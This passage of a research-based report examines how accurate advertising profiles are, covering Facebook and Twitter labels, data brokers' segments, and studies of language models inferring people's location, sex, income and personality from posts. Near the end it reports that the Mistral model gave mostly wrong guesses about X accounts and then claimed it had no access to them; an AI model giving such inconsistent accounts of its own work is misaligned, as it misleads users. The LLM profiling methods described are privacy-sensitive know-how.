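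Twitter's gender label was wrong for 13 of the 47 respondents who did not call themselves straight, and for 8 of the 62 who did. Part of this gap arose because Twitter sorted people only into male and female, so it had no correct label for anyone non-binary. The paper's text reports three non-binary respondents, all misgendered, while its table lists four non-binary people and three errors. Without those four, the count is 10 of 43. That is still a higher rate than for straight respondents, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The survey also spread through the researchers' own networks, and people whom Twitter had misgendered may have been more eager to answer, so its results can't establish how often such errors happened among Twitter users in general.

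### When users may be wrong about themselves

All of these studies except the one with controlled accounts treat the user's answer as ground truth, but an advertiser could object that people are poor judges of their own interests. Bashir and colleagues describe someone who doesn't realise they want a new car until they see an advert for one. *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?* (2023) cites earlier research which found that people's understanding of their ad interests depends on what they have done online and how they see themselves. People may also reject an accurate label. In the Pew survey, 36% of self-described moderates rejected their political label, compared with 20% of liberals and 25% of conservatives. Some of those moderates may read and share mostly one side's material and still consider themselves moderate.

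Bashir and colleagues tested the objection that people misjudge their own interests by asking participants whether the adverts they remembered had been useful. If the objection were right, participants should sometimes have found an advert useful even though they had rejected the interest behind it. Instead, they mostly saw little use in adverts on topics they cared little about. This is only modest evidence against the objection, because each participant gave both answers within a few minutes and may have wanted to be consistent.

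The 14 controlled accounts are better evidence, because real users could reject accurate labels to protect their self-image. About a third of the interests assigned to these accounts were wrong, close to the share real users reported. The researchers had to decide which interests counted as irrelevant, but some cases were clear, such as an interest in fruit assigned after a visit to a computer company's page.

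Users can also accept labels too readily. The ten most frequent Facebook interests among Bashir and colleagues' participants included "Food" and "Music", which few people would reject. When users approve such labels, the measured accuracy rises without showing that Facebook had learned anything. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust precise error rates for tastes, which could be too high or too low. It is much weaker for ethnicity, and it doesn't apply to gender identity, because no one is a better authority on that than the person.

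### Why false labels can pay

Facebook's managers seem to have known about the problem. The Intercept (2020) quoted internal documents unsealed in an advertiser's lawsuit, including a February 2016 memo with the line "interest precision in the US is only 41%". In another exchange, an engineer celebrated that detailed targeting brought in 18% of advertising revenue, and a manager replied that the data on users' behaviour were "almost all crap". Facebook said that the quotations were out of context and that it had never guaranteed complete accuracy.

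Labels that are often wrong can still be useful to advertisers, as with those drawn from Likes. Suppose one user in ten is a keen gardener, and an advert for garden tools gets 30 clicks per 1,000 views from gardeners and 5 from everyone else. If a "gardening" label is right 41% of the time, showing the advert only to users with that label doubles the click rate, from 7.5 to about 15 per 1,000 views.

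A label can raise clicks because of something other than the attribute it names. The nurse whose son borrows her tablet has no interest in video games, but a platform that labels her account as interested in them will probably sell more games, because her son sees the adverts. A system that learns from clicks isn't trained to correct a label that predicts them well. Hitlin and Rainie similarly point out that people who don't call themselves liberal may still behave like users who do, and that advertisers care more about the behaviour. If gay men are labelled "female" more often than straight men, the reason could be similar.

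Such errors do most of their harm to the people who are mislabeled. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues argue that misgendering can damage a person's self-esteem and sense of acceptance, and that platforms should ask users their gender rather than infer it without consent. In the Pew survey, 78% of users who thought their list was inaccurate were uncomfortable that Facebook had made it, compared with 48% of those who thought it was accurate.

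Wrong labels also harm advertisers who need to reach people with a particular attribute, not just people who click. A company that ran a message board for investors sued Facebook after paying to reach educated people with high incomes. It alleged that nearly 40% of those who saw its advert lacked a degree, an income of $250,000 or both.

Many false labels, however, may have no effect on anyone. Arrate, González Cabañas and colleagues (2018) found in *Large-scale analysis of user exposure to online advertising in Facebook* that at most 22.76% of the interests Facebook had assigned to users were related to the adverts they received. Targeting may also still work when labels are poor, because Facebook can learn directly from what people click and buy. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), who ran a field experiment with 1,810 Facebook users, argue in *Social media advertising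 loads as prices* that microtargeting improves the match between users and adverts.

### What users can still see and correct

In 2018, any Facebook user could add or remove interests, but few did, and their edits seem to have achieved little. In Bashir and colleagues' study, 17% of the American participants said they had edited their Google and Facebook profiles, but their remaining interests were no more relevant than other people's. These participants may have changed very little, or the platforms may have added new errors afterwards.

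Facebook has since withdrawn many of the labels. It announced in late 2021 that advertisers could no longer target interest categories such as race, religion, health, politics or sexual orientation. More than three months after the change, The Markup's *Facebook Promised to Remove “Sensitive” Ads. Here’s What It Left Behind* (2022) found that advertisers could still easily reach the same people. The remaining labels are mostly guesses. Open Rights Group's *Profiling by Proxy* (2025) describes how Meta, Facebook's parent company, still assigns users interests and behaviours automatically, largely from what they do online.

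By 2024, users could no longer fully remove the topics that Facebook still assigned to them, but they could mark a topic "See less". Facebook promised that this would reduce adverts on the topic and stop advertisers from targeting them by an interest in it. Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, tested the setting with 201 people, using parenting as the topic for some and weight control for others. A randomly chosen group marked their topic "See less", and all participants shared the adverts they saw over about two weeks. The setting did not significantly reduce adverts on either topic.

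Only 74 people used the control, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The researchers also asked participants who had seen no adverts on their topic to visit relevant advertisers' websites, which gave Facebook new traces. They did this to imitate people who keep browsing such sites, and they argue that the control should work for those people too.

Facebook users in 2026 can probably ask for fewer adverts on a topic but not delete a false interest. Google replaced its old settings page with My Ad Center in November 2022. People in the European Union may also have a legal right to have a wrong inference corrected.

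Such a right is hard to use when there is no label to correct. Castleman and Korolova suspect that "See less" failed because Meta had designed it around advertisers choosing their audience by interest. With Meta's newer tool, Advantage+, advertisers don't have to name any interest. Meta's system picks the audience using people's past purchases and browsing, and the behaviour of similar users, so someone who keeps getting unwanted adverts may find no false interest on their page to correct.

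## Data brokers' audience segments checked against a survey panel

Unlike Facebook and Twitter, which profile their own account holders, most data brokers have no dealings with the people in their files, so they piece together what someone does on other companies' websites. Advertisers buy the resulting ready-made audiences without seeing how the brokers built them. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, tested more than 90 of these audiences, from 19 brokers, against what people had said about themselves.

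### How a broker builds and sells a segment

Brokers usually build audience segments from third-party cookies. A cookie is a small file that a website saves in a visitor's browser to recognise it later. Many pages also carry code from other companies, each of which can save its own cookie. A broker whose code runs on a beauty site, a news site and a travel site finds the same cookie on all three and can join the visits into one browsing history without knowing the visitor's name.

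Next, the broker turns the history into labels. It might label a cookie "female" after visits to make-up sites, or put it in an older age group after visits to sites about retirement. Some brokers use simple rules like these and others use machine learning, but they keep the details secret. All the cookies with the same label form a segment, such as "sports interested" or "males 25-35".

A data management platform gathers segments from many brokers and refreshes them every day or two. Advertisers reach the people in a segment through a demand-side platform, software that buys advertising space automatically. When a browser with a cookie in the segment opens a page with space for an advert, the demand-side platform can buy that space. The broker receives a fixed fee per thousand adverts.

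Brokers record when a cookie has an attribute, but not when it lacks one. A cookie with no sports label could belong to someone uninterested in sport or to someone whose interests the broker doesn't know. Researchers can therefore measure what share of the people in a sports segment are interested in sport, but not how many sports fans the broker missed.

### Three field studies

Study One tested a whole campaign, in which six demand-side platforms showed a charity's adverts in Australia in early 2016, with instructions to reach men aged 25 to 54. Each platform's staff chose the brokers and the websites. Nielsen, an audience-measurement company, used its panel and data from Facebook to work out who had seen the adverts. On average, 59% of the adverts reached men in that age group, with a range from 40% to 72%. The platforms that reached the right people more often also showed fewer adverts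 to bots, so some platforms seem to have been better run than others.

Study Two tested the brokers' labels directly, without the platforms. Pureprofile, a company that pays people to answer surveys, had asked its members for their age and sex when they joined. In late 2016, the researchers linked the members' cookies to a data management platform for four weeks, then compared each broker's labels for those cookies with the members' answers. On average, a broker was right about 42.3% of the members' cookies it labelled "male" and 24.4% of those it labelled as belonging to men aged 25 to 54.

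Study Three used the same method for interests, and the hit rates were much higher, from 73% for travel to 87% for sport. But most people like sport or travel anyway. Measured by lift, which is the hit rate divided by the base rate, the interest segments were not much better than the age segments.

| Study | Audience | Hit rate | Base rate | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Men aged 25 to 54 | 59% | 26.5% | 2.23 |
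| Two | Men aged 25 to 54 | 24.4% | 26.5% | 0.92 |
| Two | Male | 42.3% | 50% | 0.85 |
| Two | Aged 18 to 24 | 10.7% | 10% | 1.07 |
| Two | Aged 25 to 34 | 25.7% | 18% | 1.43 |
| Two | Aged 35 to 44 | 32.0% | 18% | 1.78 |
| Three | Interested in sport | 87.4% | 67% | 1.30 |
| Three | Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% | 1.71 |
| Three | Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% | 1.30 |

The lift of 2.23 in Study One can't be attributed to the brokers alone, because the platforms also chose where the adverts appeared, and a platform can reach more men just by buying space on websites that men read. Nielsen also sells its own age and gender segments, and the researchers couldn't see whose data the platforms had bought, so Nielsen may have been checking its own segments.

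### Was the targeting really worse than random?

Two of the lifts in the table are below 1, which would mean that advertisers did worse with a broker's help than without it. For men aged 25 to 54, the low lift comes from an unfair comparison. Most of the brokers had no segment covering the full age range, so the researchers could check only their segments for men aged 25 to 44. Men in that narrower group are about 18% of internet users, compared with 26.5% for the full range. If every broker had covered only the narrower range, the lift would be 1.36. As long as more than half of them covered only that range, the average base rate was below about 22% and the lift was above 1.09. The average broker therefore probably did slightly better than chance.

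The result for "male" has a different weakness, which is that its 50% base rate describes internet users in general, while the study checked only members of a paid survey panel whose cookies the brokers had labelled. Neumann and colleagues don't report how many of them were men. If the share was 42% or less, the average broker did no worse than chance. A share that low is plausible, because in a later American study men made up only 31% to 45% of the people in five brokers' segments, compared with 49% of random visitors to the same websites. Those segments were meant to contain people who buy computer systems for their employers, so the figures may not apply to Pureprofile's panel.

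The study reports the hit rate only for "male" labels, which isn't enough to tell whether the brokers did better than chance. If the labels carried no information, the hit rates for "male" and "female" would add up to 100%, whatever the mix of men and women. So the brokers did better than chance if more than 57.7% of the "female" labels were right.

Depending on the broker, "male" labels were correct between 25.7% and 62.7% of the time. The lowest rate is hard to explain by bad guessing, because random labels would match the share of men among the broker's cookies. A reliably wrong label would still be useful, since an advertiser could buy the "male" segment to reach women. More likely, most of that broker's cookies belonged to women, or the person who answered surveys on a computer was often not the person whose browsing led to the label.

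Uncertain base rates can also make the brokers look more accurate than they are. In Study Three, a panel member counted as interested in travel if they wanted to travel at least once, for work or pleasure, or wanted to read about it. The base rate was the share of Australians with a passport, 56%. Many people without a passport would like to travel, so the true base rate was probably higher, and at 73% the lift would disappear. For a small extra test of "fashion interested" segments, which had a hit rate of 31.8%, the researchers had two candidate base rates. About 41% of Australians had recently bought clothes online, while 4.6% read fashion magazines. The first gives a lift of 0.8 and the second 6.9. Neumann and colleagues used the midpoint of the two base rates and reported a lift of 1.4, but the data can't really support any particular figure.

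### Looking for people who buy software

Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2023), in *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective for reaching the ‘right’ customers?*, avoided this problem by measuring the base rate on the same websites. They worked with a large technology company that wanted to advertise to US IT decision-makers, people who help choose or pay for their employer's computer systems. The company bought segments from five brokers in 2019 and 2020. Two sold lists of named people with their jobs and contact details, and the other three inferred who was a decision-maker from online behaviour.

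Some people in these segments saw a short survey when they visited a network of websites and apps, and had to answer it to unlock an article or another reward. The researchers collected 1,249 responses this way, and another 600 from random visitors. Anyone with even a minor part in identifying needs, choosing suppliers or signing contracts counted as a decision-maker.

Decision-makers made up 16.0% of the random visitors, 18.0% of the named lists and 10.4% of the inferred segments (a lift of 0.65). The named lists' higher share could easily be due to chance, but the inferred segments' lower share is unlikely to be.

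This is better evidence that targeting can do worse than random, but most of the gap arises because the brokers included many retired people in segments sold as corporate buyers. The three inferred segments contained many older people, and about two thirds of their members had no job, compared with 48% of the random visitors. Among respondents with jobs, the study's figures imply that 33% of the people in the inferred segments were decision-makers, compared with 39% of the random visitors and 42% of the people on the lists. The difference between the inferred segments and the random visitors is small enough to be chance, so the brokers may have been no worse than random at identifying decision-makers among people with jobs.

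The websites could do better with facts that visitors had given them directly. Of visitors who said they were men aged 45 to 64, 23.4% were decision-makers. The share was 28.2% among regular readers of technology articles and 41.8% among readers of business articles, although only 103 people took part in the test of reading habits. Asking people what they read produced a lift of 2.6, larger than any the brokers achieved in either study.

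### Why the labels miss

Shared devices are one likely cause. In Study Two, the "male" label was right for 51.4% of panel members in households without children and 37.2% of those in households with children. A larger household has more people who might use the same computer, and the broker combines their visits into one history. However, the same gap could appear without sharing if the parents on the panel were mostly mothers. Sharing also can't be the whole explanation, since the label was right only about half the time even in households without children.

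Lists of named people don't require guessing someone's job from their browsing, but they can be wrong or out of date. The 2023 study checked 1,354 people from the two lists against LinkedIn and similar sites. It found the right name at the right company for about 70%, but the job title matched for only about 17% and the location for about a quarter. Some of the job title mismatches may be different words for the same job, but a list of decision-makers isn't much use if most of the titles are wrong.

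A correct entry must then be matched to a browser or phone before an advertiser can reach the person it describes. Companies called onboarders do this by comparing the names, email addresses and phone numbers on a list with their own records. To test them, Neumann and colleagues uploaded 100,000 profiles to Google, Facebook and two specialist onboarders. They then removed the postal addresses and phone numbers, added five digits to each email address, and uploaded the profiles again, so that almost none should have matched anyone.

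Google, Facebook and one of the onboarders matched fewer than 1% of the altered profiles. The other onboarder matched 74.0% of them, compared with 75.2% of the originals. It must have been relying on something as weak as a name, which many people share. The researchers couldn't count the wrong matches because they couldn't see which browsers it had chosen, but an advertiser who saw a 75% match rate would have had no reason for concern.

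Thin browsing data also cause errors. A broker sees only the websites that carry its code or its partners' code, and someone who uses a work laptop, a home computer and a phone may appear as three people with short histories. Browsers that block third-party cookies give brokers even less data. In the 2023 study, half of the random visitors used such a browser. So did about 100 people in the inferred segments, and the study's regression implies that only about 1% of them were decision-makers, compared with 12% of the other people in those segments. Browser choice made little difference among the random visitors and the people on the named lists. The group of 100 is small, but the pattern is what one would expect if brokers were guessing from almost no data.

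Browsers and phones have limited tracking further since the 2016 fieldwork. Firefox began blocking third-party tracking cookies by default in 2019, and Safari also blocks third-party cookies. Since 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Google planned to remove third-party cookies from Chrome, the most popular browser, but dropped the plan in July 2024. In April 2025 it said it would leave the choice to users in Chrome's existing settings.

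Brokers in 2026 can therefore probably still follow many Chrome users with cookies, but they get much less data from people who use Safari, Firefox or an iPhone. This doesn't show whether their labels are better or worse than in 2016. Less browsing data should make inferences worse, but a broker that can no longer track someone might leave them out of its segments, which would reduce its coverage rather than its accuracy. Brokers may also rely more on email addresses and phone numbers, which would bring back the problems with matching.

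### Who gets an accurate profile

The same group of researchers later examined whose profiles were wrong, in five field tests with 15 brokers (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024, *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*). People with higher incomes, or who lived in affluent areas, were more likely to have a profile and more likely to have an accurate one. Earlier slides for the project, by Neumann and Tucker, report the same for homeowners and people with more education. Field research on data brokers, summarised by the Marketing Science Institute, an American research organisation (MSI, 2023), found that wrong and missing predictions about race were more common for people of colour, particularly Hispanic and Asian people.

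The likely reason is that richer people leave more traces. They spend more time online and own more devices, while people on low incomes live in what the 2024 paper calls a "data desert". Differences between the brokers, including their methods, explained almost none of the variation in accuracy. The paper says brokers can still differ in accuracy indirectly, because they have different partners and so see different people. This may explain why some brokers' hit rates in Study Two were more than double others'. It also fits the suspicion that the worst results for "male" had more to do with whose cookies a broker held than with how it interpreted them.

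In a 2022 talk, Catherine Tucker, a co-author of all these studies, said that the price of the data had no correlation with its accuracy, as Klein reports in *MIT professor sheds light on how data deserts, inaccuracy, and inequality skew digital profiles*. Tucker also argued that debates about privacy reflect the concerns of privileged people, and that low-income families have more to fear from missing data. Whether they do depends on how the data is used. Being left out of an advertising segment does a family little harm, but it could matter a great deal if a lender or an insurer used similar data.

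### What is in the records

Survey panels can test only a few attributes at a time, so other researchers have asked people to check their own records. In *What do they know about me?* (Rao, Schaub and Sadeh, 2015), eight graduate students opened the profiles that Google, Yahoo and a broker called BlueKai held on them. BlueKai drew on data from about 30 companies, and its profiles ranged from about 10 items to about 570, with entries for household income, home value and length of residence. One person's profile gave a location where they had lived about five years earlier. No one could make sense of some entries, such as "Credit Card Interest Score", which could have meant the rate someone paid or how much they wanted a new card. Rao and colleagues found profiles that were as much as 80% inaccurate, but a sample of eight gives little evidence of how common such profiles were.

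Venkatadri, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Offline Data Brokers via Facebook’s Advertising Platform*, found a way to test many more attributes. At the time, Facebook let advertisers target people using labels from data brokers such as Acxiom and Experian, which collect offline records like voter files and loyalty-card purchases. Facebook didn't show users these labels, so the researchers ran a separate advert for each one that named the label and could reach only people who had it. They asked 183 volunteers in the United States to judge 1,432 labels. The volunteers called about 40% of the labels "not at all accurate", and 56% of those about investments.

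These brokers had information on more than 90% of American Facebook users, though coverage was lower in counties with more poverty. Facebook removed the brokers' labels in October 2018. In the study, offline records also produced many errors, so the problem isn't peculiar to cookies.

More recent records have similar faults. *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues, 2025) reports how 454 brokers registered in California responded when one researcher asked for the personal data they held on the researcher. Many never answered, and only 22 sent any information. Some of it was trivial, such as a copy of the researcher's LinkedIn page or the name and email address from the request itself. A few brokers sent inferences about the researcher's behaviour and interests, sometimes thousands of them. These included several different age ranges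 and contradictory interests, and two brokers had wrongly inferred that the researcher was Hispanic or spoke Spanish.

One person's files aren't enough to calculate an error rate, but other people have also found mistakes in their profiles. The Record, a news site, interviewed a former privacy chief at a large advertising company. A broker had listed her as a Southeast Asian single mother of two, but she was married, with no children and no Asian ancestry.

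Some false entries are standard values rather than inferences about a person. Vekaria, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem*, studied websites that offer health-insurance quotes and sell visitors' answers to insurance agents. They bought nearly 400 people's records from three sellers. One seller, QuoteWizard, didn't ask for height or weight on its form, but its records included both, and about 80% of them listed the same values, 65 inches and 175 pounds. The researchers had filled in the form as an invented person who was 70 inches tall and weighed 165 pounds. When they bought that record back, everything they had typed in was correct, but the height and weight were the standard values.

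A second seller listed all 200 people in its records as married, with the same height and weight. About half of American adults are married, so many of the marriage entries must have been correct by chance. A buyer who checked a few records might easily have concluded that the seller knew who was married.

### Whether the segments pay for themselves

An advertiser can tolerate many wrong labels if the segment is cheap enough. Neumann and colleagues (2019) estimated from industry sources that a thousand ordinary display adverts cost $1.67 without targeting and $4.20 with it. Targeting raises the cost because the broker, the platform and the staff who run the campaign all take a share. The targeted adverts cost 2.51 times as much, so they need a lift of at least 2.51 to be worth buying, but the average lift in Study One was 2.23. A thousand adverts that reached men aged 25 to 54 would have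 cost about $7.10 with targeting and $6.30 without.

Targeting is easier to justify for video adverts because the space is expensive and the data fee is the same. Video adverts cost $18.90 with targeting and $11.98 without, so the lift needs to be only 1.58. At Study One's average accuracy, targeting would have cut the cost per thousand useful adverts from about $45 to $32. The choice of platform matters as much as the type of advert, since the best platform in Study One was accurate enough to make even display adverts worthwhile. But most of the lifts in Studies Two and Three are below 1.58.

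These calculations assign no value to adverts shown to people outside the target group. They therefore underestimate the value of targeting if people wrongly included in a segment still buy the product, as the nurse's son might.

For IT decision-makers, Neumann and colleagues put the price of data per thousand adverts at about $2.25 for inferred segments, $2.75 for named lists and $0.81 for segments based on websites' own information about what their visitors read. If the advertising space costs $1.36 per thousand adverts, as in the 2019 estimate for display adverts, and other fees are ignored, a thousand adverts seen by decision-makers cost about $35 with inferred segments, $23 with named lists, $8.50 with no targeting and $6 with reading-based segments.

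## Language models that guess attributes from what people write

Someone with a language model can guess a person's private attributes from their posts alone, which on many sites anyone can read, whereas a data broker needs cookies or customer lists to build its segments. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, give the example of a commuter who complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". Drivers make this turn mainly in Melbourne, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, named the city. In another of their examples, a student in Switzerland mentions having to do "RS" before university. RS is the Swiss army's basic training, which is compulsory only for men, so the student is almost certainly male.

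A language model learns about hook turns and the Swiss army during training, so it can use a clue that did not appear in any profile it was trained on.

### Eight attributes from Reddit comments

Staab and colleagues tested nine models on the hand-labelled PersonalReddit dataset. Its 520 profiles contain 5,814 comments, posted from 2012 to early 2016 in 381 forums where people were likely to reveal something about themselves, such as forums for particular cities. Each model read a user's comments, explained its reasoning and gave three guesses for each attribute, starting with the most likely.

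GPT-4's first guess was correct for 85.5% of the attributes tested, and one of its three guesses was correct for 95.2%. The second figure is high partly because three guesses can cover both options for sex and three of the four for relationship status. A guess at age counted as correct if it was within five years. Smaller models did worse. Meta's Llama 2 scored 51% in its smallest version and 66% in its largest.

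GPT-4 differed from the human labellers more in cost than in accuracy. Two of the researchers spent 112 hours labelling the profiles by hand, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 labelled them in 27.5 minutes for about $20. A determined stalker could always read everything one person had posted, but few people would have paid to have thousands of strangers' posts read. The models seldom refused the task. Google's refused most often, but only for 10.7% of requests.

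### Who decided the right answers

In the study by Staab and colleagues, the two researchers worked out the Reddit users' "true" attributes by reading their comments, without asking the users themselves. They could also see the forum names and use a search engine. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful reader. If a user had invented a wife as a joke, the reader and GPT-4 might both have put "married", and this would have counted as a success.

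As a check, both researchers labelled about a quarter of the data. Where both were reasonably certain, they agreed on 222 of 246 labels, or 90%, and most of the disagreements were small, such as one choosing Boston and the other Massachusetts. GPT-4 matched 92.7% of the labels they agreed on, so it inferred attributes nearly as well as they did, even though it didn't see the forum names.

The researchers also left out attributes they couldn't infer. Eight attributes for each of 520 users would give 4,160 labels, but the test used only the 1,066 that the labeller was at least "quite certain" about. The last column of the table below combines the two rates to show the share of all 520 users for whom GPT-4's first guess matched a label.

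| Attribute | Users with a label | GPT-4 matched the label | Matched, as a share of all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 54% | 98% | 52% |
| Location | 45% | 86% | 38% |
| Relationship status | 32% | 92% | 29% |
| Age | 23% | 78% | 18% |
| Education | 22% | 68% | 15% |
| Occupation | 14% | 72% | 10% |
| Place of birth | 8% | 93% | 7% |
| Income | 8% | 63% | 5% |

Across all eight attributes, GPT-4 matched a label in about 22% of the 4,160 cases. Many of its other guesses could have been right, particularly for sex, but nobody could check them. The table also shows that place of birth is easy to infer from comments that hint at it, but few do. Income is rarely mentioned and hard to infer even when it is, although that result rests on only 40 people.

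A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids some of these problems. It used tweets by 1,900 people, about half of them women, from a contest in guessing authors' gender that supplied the gender labels. GPT-4 correctly guessed the gender of 90.2% of them, compared with 82.2% for the contest's best specialised system. The 90.2% is lower than the 98% on Reddit, perhaps because no one had first selected people whose tweets contained a clue, though the two sites also differ in other ways.

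### Adding pictures and more posts

People also post photographs, and newer tests include them. In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used language models to invent more than 500 social-media users, each with twelve attributes, and to create their posts and matching images. Six models then tried to infer the attributes. Two judge models scored each answer from 0 to 100 against the invented profile, although both judges came from model families that were also being tested.

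Adding images to the text raised the average score for sex from 19 to 93 and for age from 7 to 44. Random guessing would have scored about 50 for sex, so the models given only text probably often gave no answer. Occupation was fairly easy to guess even without images. Income was almost impossible to guess, and no model scored above 6.

This looks inconsistent with GPT-4's 63% for income on Reddit. The results probably differ because Staab and colleagues tested income only for people whose comments had given a reader some idea of it, while Li and colleagues tested it for everybody. A seller who wants to know what each customer earns is in a situation closer to the second test.

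Li and colleagues also asked 20 computer science students to profile some of the same invented users. According to the paper, Google's Gemini averaged 54% over the twelve attributes and the students averaged 36%. But Gemini's twelve separate scores average about 49%, and the students' about 37%, so the gap was probably nearer 12 points than 18. Gemini did much better on occupation (92% against 55%) and age (61% against 22%), while the students did better on education (35% against 17%) and relationship status (30% against 21%). Both scored zero on income. The students were allowed to use search engines and language models, so the comparison wasn't strictly between people and machines.

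*What Your Posts Reveal* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests the strongest models of any of these studies. Its benchmark has 50 invented users, each with ten posts and about 31 images. Most clues mean little until the reader combines several posts. For example, one user's photo shows the name of a housing estate, but several cities have an estate with that name. A later photo shows a district name and a notice about property fees, which together identify the city and suggest that the user lives on the estate.

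Peng and colleagues built a system called Argus for such cases. It uses several models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Argus keeps a list of unconfirmed guesses, searches maps and the web for evidence, and adds a guess to the profile only when it finds enough support. It recovered 71% of the attributes that the posts revealed. A single agent with the same tools recovered 63%, and a model that read only the text recovered 34%.

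The 71% is a form of sensitivity, and it doesn't show how many of Argus's claims were true. The score doesn't penalize made-up attributes, and it counts answers that are correct but vague, such as the right city when the true value is a street address. A profiler that guesses freely can therefore score higher than a careful one. When Peng and colleagues removed the evidence-checking step, the share recovered rose to 74%, but the answers became less specific on average.

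The posts also revealed only 781 of the 1,393 attributes in the profiles, so Argus recovered about 40% of the total. Peng and colleagues had a model decide which attributes each user would reveal, and they say the benchmark isn't meant to estimate how much real people reveal.

### Authors who label themselves

In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) used labels that Reddit users had chosen for themselves for gender, age, country and personality type under Myers-Briggs, a popular scheme that classes people as, for example, introverted or extraverted. They turned more than a million comments into lists of numbers and trained simple classifiers on them, without asking a language model to reason about the content.

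Gender was the easiest attribute to predict, followed by whether the author was American and whether they were under 25. All four parts of the Myers-Briggs type were harder. Forums about personal finance revealed a lot, since people there describe their jobs and households. Unexpectedly, a forum devoted to one personality type revealed relatively little.

The gains were modest. Agarwalla and Sayer used macro F1, which combines precision (the share of guesses that are right) and recall (the share of a group's members correctly identified) for each group, then averages across groups. On this measure, the classifier beat the strategy of always naming the larger group by an average of 0.25 for gender and 0.20 to 0.23 for the personality labels. If two groups are the same size, always naming one of them scores 0.33 and guessing at random scores 0.50. A gain of 0.25 then means a score of about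 0.58, which is not far above random guessing. A single comment evidently contains little information about its author, and GPT-4's much better results came from reading many comments.

### Personality scores that repeat but don't match

People seldom state how conscientious they are, though they may post where they live. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, used recorded interviews with 555 American adults about recent emotional and social experiences. The participants also took a ten-question personality test in the same session, and 518 had complete scores. Three language models estimated the scores from the interview transcripts.

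The highest correlation for any single question was 0.27, for whether the person "tends to be lazy", which corresponds to 7% of the variance. Among the Big Five traits, the highest correlation was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and no model exceeded 0.15 on any other trait. The models also rated people too favorably. About 100 participants scored high on agreeableness, but models placed up to 300 more in that group.

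Yet the answers were very stable when Zhu and colleagues ran a fourth model, GPT-4o mini, three times on the same interviews. Agreement between runs was at least 0.81 for every trait, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and was 1.00 for conscientiousness. But the model's conscientiousness scores correlated with the questionnaire at only about 0.21, even with the transcript length that worked best.

Psychologists call the first property reliability, which means that a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Validity means that it measures what it is supposed to. To see how a score can have one without the other, think of it as a sum:

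score = trait + misreading + noise

A language model's guess about a person can reflect the trait the profiler wants to know, a misreading of the transcript, and noise. The model repeats the misreading every time it reads the same transcript. For instance, it might take long answers as a sign of extraversion, although some people talk at length only because the interviewer keeps asking questions. Noise is whatever changes from one run to the next.

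Suppose the trait accounts for 6% of the variance in a model's scores, consistent misreading of the text for 93%, and random noise for 1%, and that the three are unrelated. Two runs share the trait and the misreading, so their scores correlate at 0.99. But the scores correlate with the trait at only √0.06, or about 0.24. Averaging a thousand runs would remove nearly all the noise but none of the misreading, so a company that reran its model and got the same profile would learn almost nothing about whether the profile was accurate.

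Having the models reread a transcript is also an easy test of reliability. Psychologists usually test a questionnaire by asking the same people to answer it again some weeks later. A second interview, perhaps after a better week, might have given the models quite different material.

Some of the mismatch comes from the questionnaire, which had only two questions per trait. If its reliability were as low as 0.50, the correction used earlier for Likes would raise the best trait correlation from 0.25 to 0.35, still leaving about seven eighths of the variance unexplained.

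### Asking instead of reading

A chatbot can ask questions that help reveal someone's personality. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), 33 people each had 20 short conversations with a chatbot and then answered a 50-question personality test. The researchers had written four opening questions for each trait, such as whether the person would rather be alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. A model then scored all the conversations together. The correlations between its scores and the test results ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion.

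These figures are very uncertain because they come from only 33 people. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.64 for agreeableness and from 0.30 to 0.77 for extraversion. But a larger experiment supports the general result. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 600 Americans in which GPT-4's estimates correlated with a questionnaire at about 0.45 on average when its task was to assess personality. Its estimates were worst when it had acted as an ordinary assistant. The questions probably matter more than the choice of model, since they bring out facts that people wouldn't otherwise mention.

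The interviews and chatbot conversations don't show directly what a profiler could learn from someone's social-media posts. Matšenas and colleagues cite an earlier study of Facebook posts in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached correlations of 0.29 to 0.33, about as good as typical predictions from Likes. Di Cursi and colleagues tested GPT-4 and four small models on essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts, asking only whether each trait was present. No model was consistently reliable, and none beat the best systems from before language models, which were right about 60% of the time. Longer instructions that described each trait produced fewer unusable answers but also led the models to mark traits as present too often.

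Participants in the chatbot study rated the accuracy of both the chatbot's scores and the questionnaire's at about 4 out of 5 on average, even for agreeableness, where the two sets of scores differed clearly. As with Facebook's interest labels, a user's approval of a profile is weak evidence that it is valid.

### Guesses from a username

Some models will profile a person given little more than a username. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave models that can browse the web the username of an X account and asked for the owner's gender, age group, social class and politics. The instructions told the models to choose from a list of options that did not include "unknown" and to add nothing else.

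The researchers had set up 48 accounts for invented people, and X suspended 21 of them. Visitors to a suspended account could see only its name and picture, but the models still guessed gender and politics about as accurately for these accounts as for the rest. The numbers are small, but this suggests that the models had been relying on names and pictures all along. Mistral, a model from a French company, also gave answers, most of them wrong. When the researchers asked it to explain, it generated a response saying that it had no access to individual Twitter accounts.

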